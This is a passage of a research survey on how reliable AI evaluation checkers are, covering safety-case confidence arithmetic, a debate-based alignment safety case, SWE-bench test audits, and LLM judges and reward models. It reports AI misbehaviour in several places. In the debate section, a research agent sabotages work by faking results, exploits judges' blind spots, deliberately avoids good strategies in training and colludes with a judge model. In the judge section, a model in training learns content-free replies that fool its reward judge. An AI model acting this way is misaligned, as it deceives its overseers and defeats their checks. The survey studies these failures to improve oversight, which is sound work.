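Most safety cases have no such network, so assessors use simpler rules to combine the confidence in individual claims. The right rule depends on how the claims support the conclusion and how the doubts about them are related. Bloomfield and Rushby compare rules for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
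|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and the relation between doubts is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, and the doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, but the same causes could defeat them all | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
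| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |

When all the claims are necessary, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the individual doubts, so adding them is always safe. Multiplying confidences or doubts requires a reason to believe the claims are independent. A shared cause of error makes failures overlap. If all the claims are necessary, this makes the chance that they all hold higher than the product of the confidences suggests. If the claims are supposed to back each other up, it removes the benefit of having several. For example, multiplying the doubts about two test suites derived from the same doubtful specification would greatly overstate the assurance they provide.

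The method of combining confidences matters in Bloomfield and Rushby's diagram for software testing. They average confidences of 99% in the specification, 97% in the test results and 92% in the oracle to get 96% for the software. But averaging suits claims that cover separate parts of the risk, and this argument requires all three claims to be true. The probability of that is between 88% and 92%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the claims depend on one another, so they use a network for this example.

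*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies two of these rules to part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five, and withdrawing the model within one. Multiplying illustrative confidences in these steps and in the reasoning that connects them gives about 20% confidence in the claim. Adding the doubts instead gives more than 100%, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

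A combined confidence of 95% would require, by either rule, about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, and the full safety case has many more. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same staff and budget might serve all three steps, so the steps could fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that multiplication is exact here, because the confidence in each step already assumes that the earlier ones worked.

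### Debate as a guarantee relative to human judgment

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for relying mainly on tests of a finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it passed its tests. When a developer's main evidence is that testers found nothing wrong, the safety case depends heavily on the testers' checkers.

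Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, instead base their argument on how developers train the model. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who is right, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The hope is that one system can point out flaws in the other's answer that a person would miss. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It makes four claims:

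1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The claim that good play means few wrong answers depends on the checker. People need debate because they can't check the agent's answers against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that examines every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide each branch. A mathematical proof would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers with a feasible amount of resources. Even then, the answers would be only as good as the judge's decisions in the imaginary procedure.

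In practice a model would imitate the human judges, so the safety case needs limits on both the judges' errors and the model's errors in imitating them. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, much as the theory for random errors predicts when *J* is positive. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward a certain kind of argument, would remain. Developers could look for them by holding trial debates on mathematics problems with known answers, but good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to questions without known answers. The sketch leaves open how small the systematic error must be. The imitating model might also misrepresent human judgment deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent.

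The claim about harm is that the remaining errors can do only limited damage. The agent works in an isolated data center that developers reset after each run, and Buhl and colleagues assume that it uses every undetected error as harmfully as it can. As an invented example, suppose a run involves 2,000 actions, sabotage takes at least 50 bad ones, and ε is 0.1%. We would expect about two bad actions, far too few for sabotage. But if the judges share a blind spot and the agent learns to exploit it in 3% of its actions, there would be 60, which is enough. The developers would also run several debates on each finished research paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them. As with unanimous panels of judges, this offers no protection against an error that every debate misses.

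Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and expect good human judgment to be one of its hardest requirements. They also have no way to show that the agent isn't avoiding good strategies during training so that developers can't reinforce them. Solving that problem would not make up for bad judges, because an agent that explores more thoroughly may also find more ways to fool them.

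### Arguments for and against numerical confidence

Phrases such as "fair chance" can hide disagreement because people understand them differently. Bloomfield and Rushby say this happened in the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. Numbers can reduce this ambiguity, and they also help developers find the weakest part of an argument and decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

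They can also show how much depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate total risk as

*cR*₁ + (1 − *c*)*R*₀,

where *c* is confidence in the safety case, *R*₁ is the risk if it is right, and *R*₀ is the risk without it. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly risk of an accident at one in a million, but the risk would be one in 100 if the argument failed. With 99% confidence in the argument, the total is about one in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. More precise estimates of *R*₁ would barely change this figure, whereas better evidence about a doubtful oracle could.

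The main objection is that numbers look more precise than they are. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. An argument's layout can also raise or lower its calculated confidence. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, whose criticisms Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, consider two claims with confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each given 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that each part should get a lower figure because less evidence supports it. Barrett and colleagues note that multiplying confidences has the opposite fault, because a more thorough safety case with more explicit claims gets a lower score.

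Bloomfield and Rushby would calculate confidence in a safety argument only after reviewers have tried to refute it and found it logically sound. This order matters because the calculation covers only the claims somebody wrote down. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, outside reviewers of a missile defense system found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

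Reviewers still need a source for the input probabilities. Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the usual panel of human experts with language models, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But models that share a mistaken view could give the same wrong number every time, so the confidence figure would depend on an LLM judge that someone has to audit.

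## Audits of test suites

Test suites are easier to audit than most checkers, because anyone can rerun a test and read the code being tested. Much of the auditing has focused on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue that a human developer has already resolved. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch.

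The benchmark grades a model's patch with tests that came with the developer's fix, the *reference patch*. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others pass both before and after a correct fix, and are used to check whether the model's patch has broken something. The model has no access to the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

The developer wrote the tests to check a fix that already existed, not to separate every correct patch from every wrong one. The tests may skip cases that the developer's fix obviously handled, so a wrong patch can pass. They may also depend on details of that fix, such as the name of a new function, so a correct patch that differs in those details can fail. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen out unfair tasks. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. Most of the audits below concern that set.

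### Two wrong patches that pass

PolyFit, a function in the Python charting library seaborn, fits a curve to a set of points. One issue was a request for it to handle missing data. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch by an IBM agent that passed the official test. The patch removes missing values from the x and y lists separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths.

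The program removes missing values from the x and y lists separately before it fits a line. Suppose the data are five points on the line y = 2x, with x running from 1 to 5. If the third point is missing both coordinates, four matching pairs remain and the fit is right. If it is missing only its x value, four x values and five y values remain, and the program stops with an error. The official test covers only data with gaps in both lists, but the test that Yu, Zhu and colleagues added exposes the error.

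A third case would be worse because no error would appear. If the third point has lost its x value and the second its y value, both lists have four entries. The x values are 1, 2, 4, 5 and the y values are 2, 6, 8, 10, so the program would pair x = 2 with y = 6 and fit a curve to a point that was never in the data.

A patch can also repair the function named in the issue and break another one. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. Fixing the issue meant changing how escape() formats its output. Another function, urlize(), reverses that formatting before it processes web addresses, so the reference patch updates both. A patch by the coding agent Trae updated only escape(), so urlize() still tried to reverse the old format. The patch passed because the official tests call escape() but not urlize().

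Neither error requires an agent to tamper with its tests, or even to aim at passing them.

### How many passing patches are wrong

The usual way to find such patches is to add tests and see which accepted programs now fail. In 2023 the EvalPlus project built the HumanEval+ suites this way, making new inputs by altering old ones, for example by removing or repeating a list item. Li and colleagues put the resulting drop in pass rates at 15–20% on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of exercises. Whole software projects are harder to test this way because a new test has to go in the right place and may need something like a working database.

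SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of each project's existing tests on 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 (7.8%) broke something that the project's developers would have noticed in an ordinary test run.

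To find errors that existing tests miss, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests on which a passing patch and the reference patch behave differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. Different behavior isn't always wrong, although Li and colleagues cite this figure as the share of incorrect patches. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Issues often don't specify what the program should do in an unusual case.

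An estimated 11% of all passing patches are wrong, counting only definite errors. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues had a model write new tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Two people then reviewed the cases where a passing patch and the reference patch gave different results. They found inadequate tests on 23 of the 300 Lite tasks and 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) for Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) for Verified. These percentages exclude passing patches on all other tasks, so they don't describe either benchmark as a whole.

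The software that reads the test results also had faults. If a log entry ran over two lines, for example, the software could mistake the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. Fixing it exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. With the new tests and the repaired software, the leading agent's score on Verified fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

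Two 2026 studies found more errors by attacking the tests. Li and colleagues made small changes to each task's reference patch, such as reversing a condition or shifting a boundary. For 385 of the 500 Verified tasks (77%), at least one altered patch still passed. This figure counts gaps that could let a wrong patch pass, not errors that agents have made, and some of the altered patches may be harmless. A model then wrote tests to close the gaps and produced usable ones for 211 tasks. The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

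Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added two kinds of test. They traced which lines of code affect the patched lines or depend on them, and had a model write tests for any that the existing tests never run. Because a test can run a faulty line and still pass, they also had a model write plausible but wrong versions of the reference patch, and a new test for each version that passed the tests. The resulting suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

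| Study | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, existing tests | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, with manual review | The same 877 | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues, new tests | 584, only on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850 from ten agents | 8.5% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |

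All these figures are shares of accepted patches, so they correspond to 1 minus precision. The tests' false-acceptance rate *f* is higher. In the study by Yu, Cao and colleagues, 30 agents attempted 500 tasks each, and the official tests rejected 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts. If all the rejected attempts were wrong and the new tests are right, the official tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, so *f* is about 36%. The same calculation for Li and colleagues gives about 22%.

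### Whether stronger tests reject valid patches

The new tests are checkers too. Whoever wrote them used the reference patch to decide what counts as correct, so the tests may require incidental details of that patch's behavior.

To prevent this, Yu, Cao and colleagues used a model to find and loosen tests that required incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message, or that rejected a rewritten but equivalent version of the reference patch. People who inspected the results still found over-specific tests on 53 of the 500 tasks. The total of 2,184 rejections was counted after they corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches, so nearly a quarter of the total depends on the corrections.

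Yu, Cao and colleagues' leading example is debatable. It concerns a Django issue about passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Another 25 patches don't, and they fail a new test that supplies a number as the password. Those patches are wrong only if Django should accept numeric passwords, and in Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue, the only requested change is to how the password is passed.

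Li and colleagues ran each new test on rewritten versions of the reference patch, with variables renamed and loops restructured, and discarded any test that one of these versions failed. They screened the rest with a language model. These two steps removed 23% of the candidate tests. Two of the researchers then examined 66 of the rejected agent patches and judged them wrong, except for one case they called ambiguous. Rewriting the reference patch reveals tests that depend on its form, but not tests that depend on a choice the developer made where the issue allowed several.

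Li and colleagues also ran the UTBoost method, with the same language model, on the ten agents' patches. It rejected 129 of them and their own method rejected 329, but only 14 patches were on both lists. If both methods were accurate and found most of the errors, the lists would overlap far more, so either many wrong patches remain undiscovered, or some of the rejections are mistaken, or both.

### Correct patches that fail

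Finding correct patches that the official tests reject requires examining failures, because adding tests can't uncover them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified tasks that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

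That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Their error rate is probably lower, since OpenAI chose to audit tasks on which a strong model struggled. Epoch AI, a research group, got a lower figure from a smaller sample. It examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid, which suggests an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark.

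The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforces details of the reference patch. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check for things the description leaves out. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark describes only one of them and tests for all three.

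Tests that wrongly reject independent solutions can favor a model that remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks.

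OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks several times each, running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

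The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI finally estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. One possible reason is that the filter and the agents worked partly from failed attempts, which draw attention to tests that are too strict rather than to tests that let incomplete patches pass.

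The engineers also saw the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the reviews were not fully independent. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so both totals exclude any flaws the filter missed.

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests do not seem stronger. When Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

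### Tests written by models

Outside benchmarks, coding agents usually have no reference patch or hidden tests, so they write their own tests to decide whether a patch works. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how good these tests are. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, had 12 coding agents write tests for each task, and ran those tests on the patches. They used the official tests to determine which patches counted as correct, after a language model and human reviewers had removed tasks with poor official tests.

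A common way to judge a test written by a model is to check that it fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, did both on 59% of tasks. On the rest, they missed the original fault, rejected the reference patch, or gave no usable result. The same tests rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only 50% of correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74% of wrong patches and accepted 76% of correct ones.

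GPT-5.6-sol's tests have *t* = 0.50 and *f* of at most 0.11, while Claude Opus 4.8's have *t* = 0.76 and *f* of at most 0.26. Claude Opus 4.8's tests have the higher *J*, but an acceptance from GPT-5.6-sol's tests is stronger evidence, provided the agent can tolerate discarding half of its correct patches. Only 9% of GPT-5.6-sol's suites correctly classified the reference patch and every other patch for their task, and no other agent did better.

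Some of these disagreements are not clearly errors by the model. In one task for the web server Caddy, the model's tests required an error message when a certain setting was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests require one. They also didn't check the order of some addresses, which the official tests check even though the issue doesn't mention it. Lu and colleagues therefore measure agreement between two sets of tests, and sometimes neither set is clearly more correct.

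A more basic problem arises when the tests and the program are based on the same misunderstanding. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced one by adding a single false sentence to the task description, for example that a list is sorted. They left everything else unchanged, including the hidden tests. A model wrote 64 programs and its own tests, and the program that did best on those tests became the answer.

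In one task, a program must decide whether swapping numbers between two lists can make every number in the first list even. Under the false premise, the chosen program treated every number after the first even one in the second list as even. Given [1, 3] and [2, 5], it would count two even numbers in the second list and answer yes, but there is only one, so the right answer is no. The model's tests included no second list with an odd number after an even one, because the model that wrote them had been given the same false sentence. A correct program was among the 64, but the tests favored the wrong one.

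With the largest open model in the study, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the false sentence lowered the share of correct final answers on HumanEval+ from 86% to 72%. The share of tasks with at least one correct program among the 64 fell less, from 91% to 84%. Removing the sentence from only the test writer's instructions, while keeping the same programs, reduced the number of bad choices, which is direct evidence that the tests caused some of them.

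In a comparison using a smaller Qwen model, adding more tests of the same kind raised the share of correct answers by only one percentage point, while a separate reviewer that looked for fragile programs without relying on the false premise raised it by up to 5.4 points. The models are mostly small and old, and the experimenters chose the misunderstanding, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents. But whatever the model's size, an agent that misreads an issue and then writes tests from the same reading will confirm its own mistake.

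### Blaming the model for the checker's mistake

Even carefully designed checkers go wrong. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to revive old scientific software and to rebuild engineering programs from public specifications. They recorded 28 defects in the hidden graders while building and auditing them. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept wrong work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

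The counts include twelve times as many false rejections as false acceptances, but the true ratio may be lower, because people usually look into a surprising failure and rarely question a pass. One of the two false acceptances came from a task on fluid flow, where the specification included formulas for the answer and the grader relied on the program's own report of its accuracy. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could evaluate the formulas and report an error of zero, and it passed in full after someone renamed one of its outputs.

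Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether the method a specification prescribes can reach the passing threshold. They also recompute any figure that a program reports about itself, and they investigate the grader when several independently written programs agree with each other but not with it. Such agreement doesn't prove the grader wrong, since programs written from the same misleading description may share a mistake.

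### What a benchmark score can support

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions for trusting a score. *Outcome validity* means that a passing result shows the agent completed the task. *Task validity* means that only an agent with the ability being tested can complete it. The audits above mostly concern outcome validity.

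A test suite can overstate an agent's ability even if its verdicts are right. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket, and the correct outcome is to change nothing. An agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

On SWE-bench, a pass shows only that a patch removes the symptom the tests reproduce and that the other behavior they cover still works. It doesn't show that the project's maintainers would accept the patch, because they also care about readability and fit with the rest of the code, which the tests don't measure.

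An overall score is harder to interpret because the two kinds of error partly cancel. Suppose an agent correctly solves 70% of the tasks, but the tests accept wrong patches on another 15% and reject correct ones on 10% of all tasks. The score is 75%, close to the true 70%, even though a quarter of the verdicts are wrong.

Small score differences between agents mean little. In the study by Yu, Cao and colleagues, the five leading agents originally scored within 2.4 points of each other, and their order changed under the stronger tests. But across all 30 agents, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.82, so large gaps mostly remained.

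Bad tests alone also cannot explain large gains over time. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if agents had gone from failing every broken task to passing every one, that would account for only about 30 of the 57 percentage points. Some of the rest could come from models having seen the solutions, although OpenAI found less evidence of this on Pro than on Verified.

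Near the top of the scale, a score may no longer measure ability. If the 82 flawed tasks on SWE-bench Verified were impossible without inside knowledge, an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so further progress would soon have required guessing or remembering what the tests checked for.

How much these errors matter depends on what the score is used to argue. OpenAI says such results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. If a developer argues that a model's patches are reliable enough to use without review, false acceptances are the dangerous errors. If the developer argues instead that a model is too weak to do serious harm, false rejections are more dangerous, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

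## Audits of answer checkers, LLM judges and reward models

To audit an answer checker, an LLM judge or a reward model, auditors usually collect a fixed set of outputs, label which ones are right, and compare the checker's verdicts with those labels. The labels come from people, an answer key, or the way the auditors constructed the outputs. The comparison gives *t* and *f* for that set of outputs. Auditors can't improve these checkers by adding tests, as they can with a weak test suite.

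### Answer checkers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four rule-based checkers that compare a model's final answer to a math problem with an answer key. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a final period. Any rejection of such a rewrite is certainly a false rejection, so the audit didn't need human labels.

The most lenient checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites it is meant to handle. The strictest, a widely used software library called math-verify set to read plain expressions, accepted 53.8%. The same library accepted 79.9% when set to read LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. The two settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of rewrites, so a model's reported math score can depend on a setting that papers rarely mention.

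Most of the mistakes were trivial. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. Another checker never rejected a correct rewrite but returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, usually because it couldn't parse the text. It also accepted some wrong answers because it tolerates an error of one part in 10,000, so if the right answer is 10,000, it accepts 10,001. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and above 10,000 it accepted every such answer for which it returned a verdict.

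Xin's percentages describe a list of rewrites, and models don't produce all of those forms equally often. Gupta and Joshi collect results on real outputs, where the checkers' errors are also mostly false rejections. In mathematics, rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

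### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge can recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar format, but it is more likely than a rule-based checker to accept a wrong one. The table compares the rates Gupta and Joshi report for a rule-based checker and an LLM judge with those for two reward models from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). The last column applies these rates to a generator that is right 20% of the time. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

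| Checker | Questions | *t* | *f* | *J* | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |
| LLM judge | MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 38% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 88% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 44% |

Model-based checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers, but AceMath-7B-RM accepts only 2.0% of them, while rejecting 39.2% of correct answers. Its *J* is not much higher than the LLM judge's, but its approval is far stronger evidence that an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi note that the wrong answers in this calibration set were artificial corruptions of correct ones. These may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers may be higher than 2.0%.

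Judges reject correct answers mainly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in *Variation in Verification* rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. *Variation in Verification* reports that judges often worked out their own solution and compared the response with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved a mistake in the judge's solution.

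### Judges of harmful content

Researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to get harmful answers out of it, and an LLM judge often decides whether each attempt succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four judges built for this purpose. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five common attack methods, and people rated how harmful 6,642 answers were.

Since most attempts end in a refusal, the researchers had people rate only the answers that a fifth judge had flagged as harmful. The raters found about 22% of those harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the ratings both support 22%.

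The researchers then compared the other four judges with the human ratings. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the passing score would not have helped much. For one judge, the area under the ROC curve on Llama-3.1-8B's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance.

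Earlier tests had found close agreement between such judges and people. The researchers give three reasons for the difference:

- **Attacks:** some methods distort the model's answers, so they no longer resemble the harmful text that judges learned to recognize.
- **Models:** each model has its own style. The HarmBench judge was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests, but on up to 58% of Gemma 27B's.
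- **Topics:** subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

The researchers' choice of answers also made the test harder. They left out obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, and kept harmless answers that one judge had already wrongly flagged, which other judges were therefore more likely to get wrong too. Accuracy over all attempts would probably be much higher. The result still matters for published attack results, because those depend on the flagged answers.

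An attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of the model's answers to a request as harmful. One method in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

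That correction suits an evaluation that stops at the first flag. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. If each flagged answer had a 22% chance of being harmful, and the chances were independent, a set of five would include at least one harmful answer 71% of the time.

When a checker wrongly flags a harmless output, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This error is a false rejection for a developer trying to show that the model is safe, but a false acceptance for a researcher claiming that a new attack works, because the researcher counts each flag as a success. In the researcher's case, the errors support a claim that may be untrue.

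Missed harm undermines a claim of safety. This audit can't show how often the fifth judge misses harm, because nobody rated the answers it passed. Other evidence suggests that judges can miss harm often when under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites experiments in which deliberate manipulation made judges classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as safe.

### Disagreement about what is safe

Judges also disagree more about some kinds of harm than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges one group of requests about violence, crime and similar topics, and another about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. No judge rated more than 10% of the first group as safe. The share of the second group rated as safe ranged from 13% for Gemma to 81% for Llama.

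The judges then assessed GPT-4o mini's answers to these requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the answers in the second group unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges were more lenient. This is partly a disagreement about the safety standard, which a more accurate judge wouldn't settle, because someone has to decide whether careful financial advice from a chatbot is acceptable.

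Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. They translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict on every one of its own answers in the second group, in all six languages. A judge that approves everything would also be perfectly consistent.

Because verdicts can match by chance, Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Gemma's safety verdicts on the second group matched across languages 98.75% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.29 because it gave nearly every item the same verdict. Its alpha on the first group was 0.75.

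### Approval of answers with no content

A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still approve a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run failed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given each question and its reference answer, and decided whether the model's response matched the reference. The model in training learned to write only a short, generic opening to a solution, and the judge kept rewarding it. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the model's outputs eventually consisted of one such phrase.

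Zhao, Liu and colleagues then tested ten content-free responses, including punctuation marks and generic openings, on five sets of questions. A judge should reject these responses every time. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average.

| Judge | Content-free responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% |
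| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% |

These models are older, and current ones may do better. But larger models were not reliably safer. Qwen2.5-72B did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B. Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the content-free responses on one general set of questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics.

An ordinary audit would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The normal responses presumably all attempted an answer, so the audit didn't test how the judge handles responses that contain no answer.

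Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked better on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the reference. On open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, hiding it reduced the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

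Zhao, Liu and colleagues also retrained a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong to its 160,000 original examples. The retrained judge accepted 0.1% of the content-free responses, and its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.90. They did not use it as a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which researchers hardened judges against known triggers, then searched again and found new triggers that worked 9–31% of the time.

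### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much judges from different companies share mistakes. It tests nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

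If two judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, then *k* judges are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of pairs. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates, including on difficult pairs, would have reached about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on two similar datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel can still protect against choosing a bad one.

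Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. Similarly, the four judges in the safety audit were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong on some kinds of request.

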